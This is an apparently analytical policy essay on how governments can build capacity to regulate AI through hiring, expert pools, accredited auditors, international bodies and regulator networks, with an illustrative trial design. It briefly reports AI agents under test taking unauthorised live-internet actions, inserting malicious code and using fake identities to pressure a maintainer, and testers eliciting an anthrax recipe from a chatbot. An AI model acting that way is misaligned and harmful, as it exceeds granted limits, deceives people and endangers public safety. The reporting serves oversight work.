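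In an open letter, eight European think tanks and dozens of experts asked the European Commission to increase its enforcement officials from 36 to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news brief. At the same top British rate, 160 specialists would cost about £27 million a year, a small sum when shared among 27 countries. Recruiting them would be harder. The AI Office would need 124 more people, and if one in ten left each year, a rate assumed here for illustration, it would have to hire more than 160 to reach the target. It has made a start, with 38 more people due to begin monitoring AI companies, according to a July report in Fortune (2026). But Lawfare describes the supply of independent evaluators who can assess the most advanced models as even thinner than the office's own safety unit.

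Governments therefore recruit from each other. Transformer found that at least two of the AI Office's staff moved to the British institute in 2025. The office had also hired from the institute. These moves help one government by taking staff from another. High pay increases the total number of skilled people in government when it draws them out of companies, but few countries can match British pay. A network increases the number of people with the skill by teaching existing inspectors.

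Hiring experts doesn't bring legal powers either. Wählisch (2026) points out in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the British institute can find a dangerous capability but can't necessarily make the company strengthen its safeguards or delay a release. He also notes how easily a new administration changed the American institute's purpose in 2025. A network spread over many countries is less exposed to any one election, though it can still lose a member because of one.

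A network costs much less than hiring. A single specialist at the top British rate costs almost twice what the East African anti-corruption association collects each year for its secretariat and annual meetings. But an agency with nobody to send gets nothing from a meeting, so it has to do some hiring first.

### Sharing experts at home

A country may have dozens of regulators that each need a specialist for a few weeks a year. The British government's Office for AI commissioned the Alan Turing Institute to study this problem, and the institute's researchers interviewed staff at regulators of different sizes and sectors. *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* reports that many regulators were at an early stage with AI, and that all had similar difficulties, including limited skills, tight resources and poor coordination with other regulators. The existing forums covered only some of the regulators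 and some of their needs, and lacked secure funding.

The study proposed an AI and Regulation Common Capacity Hub that would train staff, build shared tools, look for gaps in the rules, and help regulators share people and equipment. Regulators would join voluntarily but with strong incentives, and small ones would have to benefit as much as large ones. The interviewees also wanted a politically independent host with recognised expertise in AI. The Turing Institute fits that description well, so it had an interest in the recommendation, but the interviewees' complaints are still believable.

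A shared pool of 20 specialists, each paid £105,000 at British institute rates, would cost about £2.5 million a year with pensions. If 40 regulators each hired one specialist instead, they would pay about £4.9 million, and every specialist would work alone. These figures are only illustrative, but savings like this make sharing appealing to small agencies. National pooling also requires less adaptation than an international network, because a method written for one British regulator needs little change to fit another's law.

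There is no public sign that anyone built the hub. The OECD's register of AI policies lists the project, *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (2025), with a start year of 2022 and the status "Inactive – initiative complete", which probably refers to the study rather than the hub. The hub depended on the government paying for it and on regulators committing their own staff, and each regulator had a reason to wait for the others. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum covers some of the same ground, but it leaves out many of the smaller bodies that needed the hub most.

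The EU's AI Act provides for a form of pooling, a scientific panel of independent experts whom the Commission selects. According to Marcelin, the panel is meant to support the AI Office and national market surveillance authorities that ask for help. But an authority has to know enough to ask, and most of the experts haven't inspected products for a regulator. They could tell an inspector whether a vendor's statistics make sense, while a colleague from another authority could tell her which document to request next.

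### Paying outside assessors

Governments don't need their own staff to do every assessment. In most countries, private accountants audit companies' books and public bodies supervise the accountants. Garcia and Siegel Singh propose something similar for AI in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). They write that AI companies currently either evaluate their own models or choose who does it.

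Under their plan, a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards and oversee them. Companies that opted in would pay fees to fund the audits, but the clearinghouse would assign the auditors, so an auditor would have less reason to please a company in the hope of being chosen again. The authors prefer private auditors under public supervision partly because they expect recent Supreme Court decisions to weaken the independence of federal agencies.

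Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes, as an alternative, a pooled fund run by an independent non-profit. The fund would define who counts as an independent assessor, for instance by requiring good security and experience in attacking models to find their weaknesses. Competing companies could then pay for shared assessments with less risk of breaking antitrust law.

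The opt-in fee is the weakest part of the clearinghouse proposal. A company that expects a bad result can stay out, and a clearinghouse that depends on fees may hesitate to drive companies away. The American thrift supervisor that courted lenders with lax rules had the same incentive. A law could make both the audits and the fee compulsory.

Expertise also still has to be paid for. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit founded by OpenAI's former policy chief, Miles Brundage, wants $13 million to fund 14 staff for two years, or about $460,000 per person per year, according to AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*. It had raised $7.5 million. The institute works on standards for audits, so firms that carry out audits may need more or less.

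Outside auditors suit a regulator that needs an independent verdict on a complicated model and has the money or legal power to get one. The skill stays with the auditor, though, and agency staff still have to decide what the auditor should examine and notice if the report leaves out the difficult question. A network is a good place to learn how to do both, because many agencies will be reading reports from the same few firms.

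### One body for every country

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) with leaders and ministers from 18 other countries and the president of the European Commission. The statement asks companies to accept independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release. It asks governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluation. It also asks UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models reach agreed levels of capability.

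Support grew to 26 countries within four days, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). The call didn't give the proposed institution a budget or a staff. If 20 countries equally split a budget the size of the British institute's, each would pay £3.3 million a year. That would be trivial for Germany but a lot for Moldova, both of which signed.

A central body has some advantages over a network. Kenya could use its evaluations without recruiting a hundred specialists, and a treaty could give the body inspection rights that no network can grant. It could also employ permanent teachers, whereas a network borrows officials who have full-time jobs at home.

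But a central body's powers would depend on the countries where the developers are. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, lists the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed the call by 22 September. Only five of the ten founders of the testers' network were on the original list of signatories. At the UN Security Council the next day, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes China's position as the opposite. It also reports a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, so the United States will cooperate on some things without a world body.

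Later proposals have been less centralised or less specific. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating advanced models, with shared standards and tools. It adds that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree on an inclusive framework for AI risks within a year, as Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported. A year would be fast even for a modest agreement, but regulators can start exchanging staff without waiting for one.

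The table matches common shortages with the remedy that addresses each most directly.

| What the agency lacks | Most direct remedy | What a network can add |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone to do the work | Hiring | Training, once somebody is in post |
| A specialist for a few weeks a year | A national pool or the EU's scientific panel | Advice from an agency that has used such a specialist on a similar case |
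| An independent verdict on one model | An accredited outside assessor | Practice in questioning the assessor's report |
| Access to models developed abroad | A treaty body that includes the developers' home countries | Shared results from members that have access |
| Experience of its own kind of case | A network | |

A network is therefore the best choice only when an agency already has staff and legal powers but few or no colleagues in its own country who do the same job. This situation is fairly common, and Finland's medicines agency is an example. In the other rows, a network is a useful addition, but a government that offered one instead of staff or powers would mainly be saving money.

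### What makes AI different

Tax, banking and privacy regulators built their networks under conditions that AI regulators don't fully share. Four differences seem most important.

The first is speed. An auditor who learned transfer pricing in 2016 can still use most of it, but a test for AI models may be out of date within a year. If an authority takes eight months to adapt a test that stays useful for twelve, it gets four months of use. Such short-lived tests harm networks that mainly share finished tools. They also raise the number of members that must share the cost before a network saves money, because each adaptation is useful for less time. The speed of change also means that nobody has decades of experience to teach. The Commission's team for online platforms could draw on years of competition cases, as Lawfare points out, while many AI inspectors will learn from colleagues only a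 few months ahead of them.

On the other hand, frequent change makes regular contact more valuable. If a new model defeats a common test in Singapore, a tester in Canada needs to know that week, and a manual published once a year would be too late. I expect rapid change to favour small groups that talk often, as the testers did during their 2024 pilot, over large ones that meet twice a year.

A few powerful developers supply the models behind products in almost every country, which strengthens the case for a network. Zambian and Georgian tax auditors mostly examine different companies, so they can share methods but few facts. But two AI authorities may be examining chatbots built on the same model, so what one learns about the model's faults is directly useful to the other. However, regulators depend on these companies for access. Wählisch adds that companies can cite government testing in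 their reports without disclosing what the testers found. To address this, the members of a network could agree to test a model only if they may publish a summary of their findings. A single institute that insisted on this might lose its access, but a company would find it harder to refuse ten institutes that did.

The need to keep security information secret is a clearer obstacle to networks. The Star describes British testers who used a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe for anthrax. A colleague abroad could learn a lot from watching, but the details would also help an attacker. The testers' institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. Bank supervisors also handle confidential information, but leaks of it rarely help anyone make a weapon.

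The risk of a leak grows with membership. If each member has a 2% chance of leaking something in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with ten members and 64% with fifty. Tests of weapons knowledge and hacking therefore belong in small groups of vetted staff, which will leave out most poorer countries. Secrecy matters less for most of the software that national inspectors will see. For example, a method for checking whether a recruitment program rejects older applicants can be shared with every member.

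Failures are often easier to share than attack methods. Wählisch recounts that in July 2026, AI agents that the British institute was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The institute had given the agents internet access without actively monitoring them. It published what had happened and set out to change its practices, so Germany's new institute can learn from the mistake before running its own test.

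Finally, AI regulators have no equivalent of tax revenue to show that their work succeeds. This makes it harder for a network to win funding, since a finance minister can more easily see the value of a $125 return on every dollar than the value of a regulator asking a vendor a better question. The lack of such a figure may still help learning. The tax programme had little reason to find out whether auditors had improved because its revenue figure was already impressive, whereas an AI network that wants evidence of success will have to measure skill.

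### Testing whether members learned anything

Organisers can measure inspectors' skill if they start early enough. An AI network should test inspectors before they receive any help, so that it has more evidence than the Norwegian tax programme had after seven years.

New AI authorities have few old cases to reuse as tests, so the organisers would have to write a mock one. The file would contain an invented vendor's documentation, test results and answers to an inspector's letters, with faults planted in them. For example, the data used to test a recruitment program might include nobody over 50. Inspectors would get a day to find the faults and draft their next questions to the vendor. Markers who don't know where an inspector works would then count the faults she found. They should also count her false alarms, because an inspector who objected to everything would find every fault.

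Non-members should take the same test. Keen authorities may join first, so the fairest comparison is between authorities that all applied but started at different times. If more apply than the network can take at once, it can draw lots to decide who starts now and who starts in a year.

Here is a small design with invented numbers. Twenty-four authorities apply, and each enters four inspectors. All 96 inspectors examine a file with 20 planted faults. A draw then picks twelve authorities to start immediately, while the other twelve wait. A year later, all the inspectors examine a different file. Half of the authorities in each group get the two files in the opposite order, in case one is easier.

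| Group | Faults found before | Faults found a year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started immediately | 8 | 13 | +5 |
| Waited | 8 | 10 | +2 |

The estimated effect of the programme is 5 − 2 = 3 faults. If the network had tested only its members, it would have claimed an effect of five faults, including two that came from things like ordinary experience and getting used to the test.

Three extra faults could still be luck. Inspectors in one office learn from each other, so the design has 24 independent results, not 96. Suppose the change varies between authorities with a standard deviation of 3 faults. The margin of error at 95% confidence is then

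*2.07 × √(3²/12 + 3²/12) ≈ 2.5*

and the true effect probably lies between 0.5 and 5.5 faults. With only 12 authorities, six in each group, the margin would be about 3.9, and the same result would be consistent with no effect at all. A small network could combine the results of several yearly intakes, or use two files per test to reduce the noise.

The two rounds take 192 inspector-days across 24 agencies, less than one person-year in total. Somebody also has to write the files, keep them secret until everyone has finished, and mark the answers.

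A draw couldn't decide who takes part in the AI Board's market surveillance subgroup, because all EU countries already belong to it and nobody could shut half of them out for a year. The network could instead stagger the more expensive help, such as secondments and joint inspections. Waiting authorities would still learn something from colleagues at the subgroup's meetings, which would make the programme look less effective than it is. Results from authorities outside the EU that take the same test would give a rough idea of how much the effect is understated.

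A second follow-up should come after some of the trained inspectors have left. Suppose that two years after the start, a newcomer has replaced one of the four inspectors in each early authority, and the three who stayed still find 13 faults each. If the newcomer finds 8, as untrained inspectors did at the beginning, the authority's average is 11.75. If she finds 11, it is 12.5. Because these averages are so close, the organisers should report newcomers' scores separately. The waiting group will have joined by then, so newcomers can only be compared with the original score of 8, and they may differ from earlier recruits. But if newcomers across a dozen authorities keep scoring about 8, the offices aren't passing on what their inspectors learned abroad, and the next year's money would be better spent on teaching inside them than on more trips.
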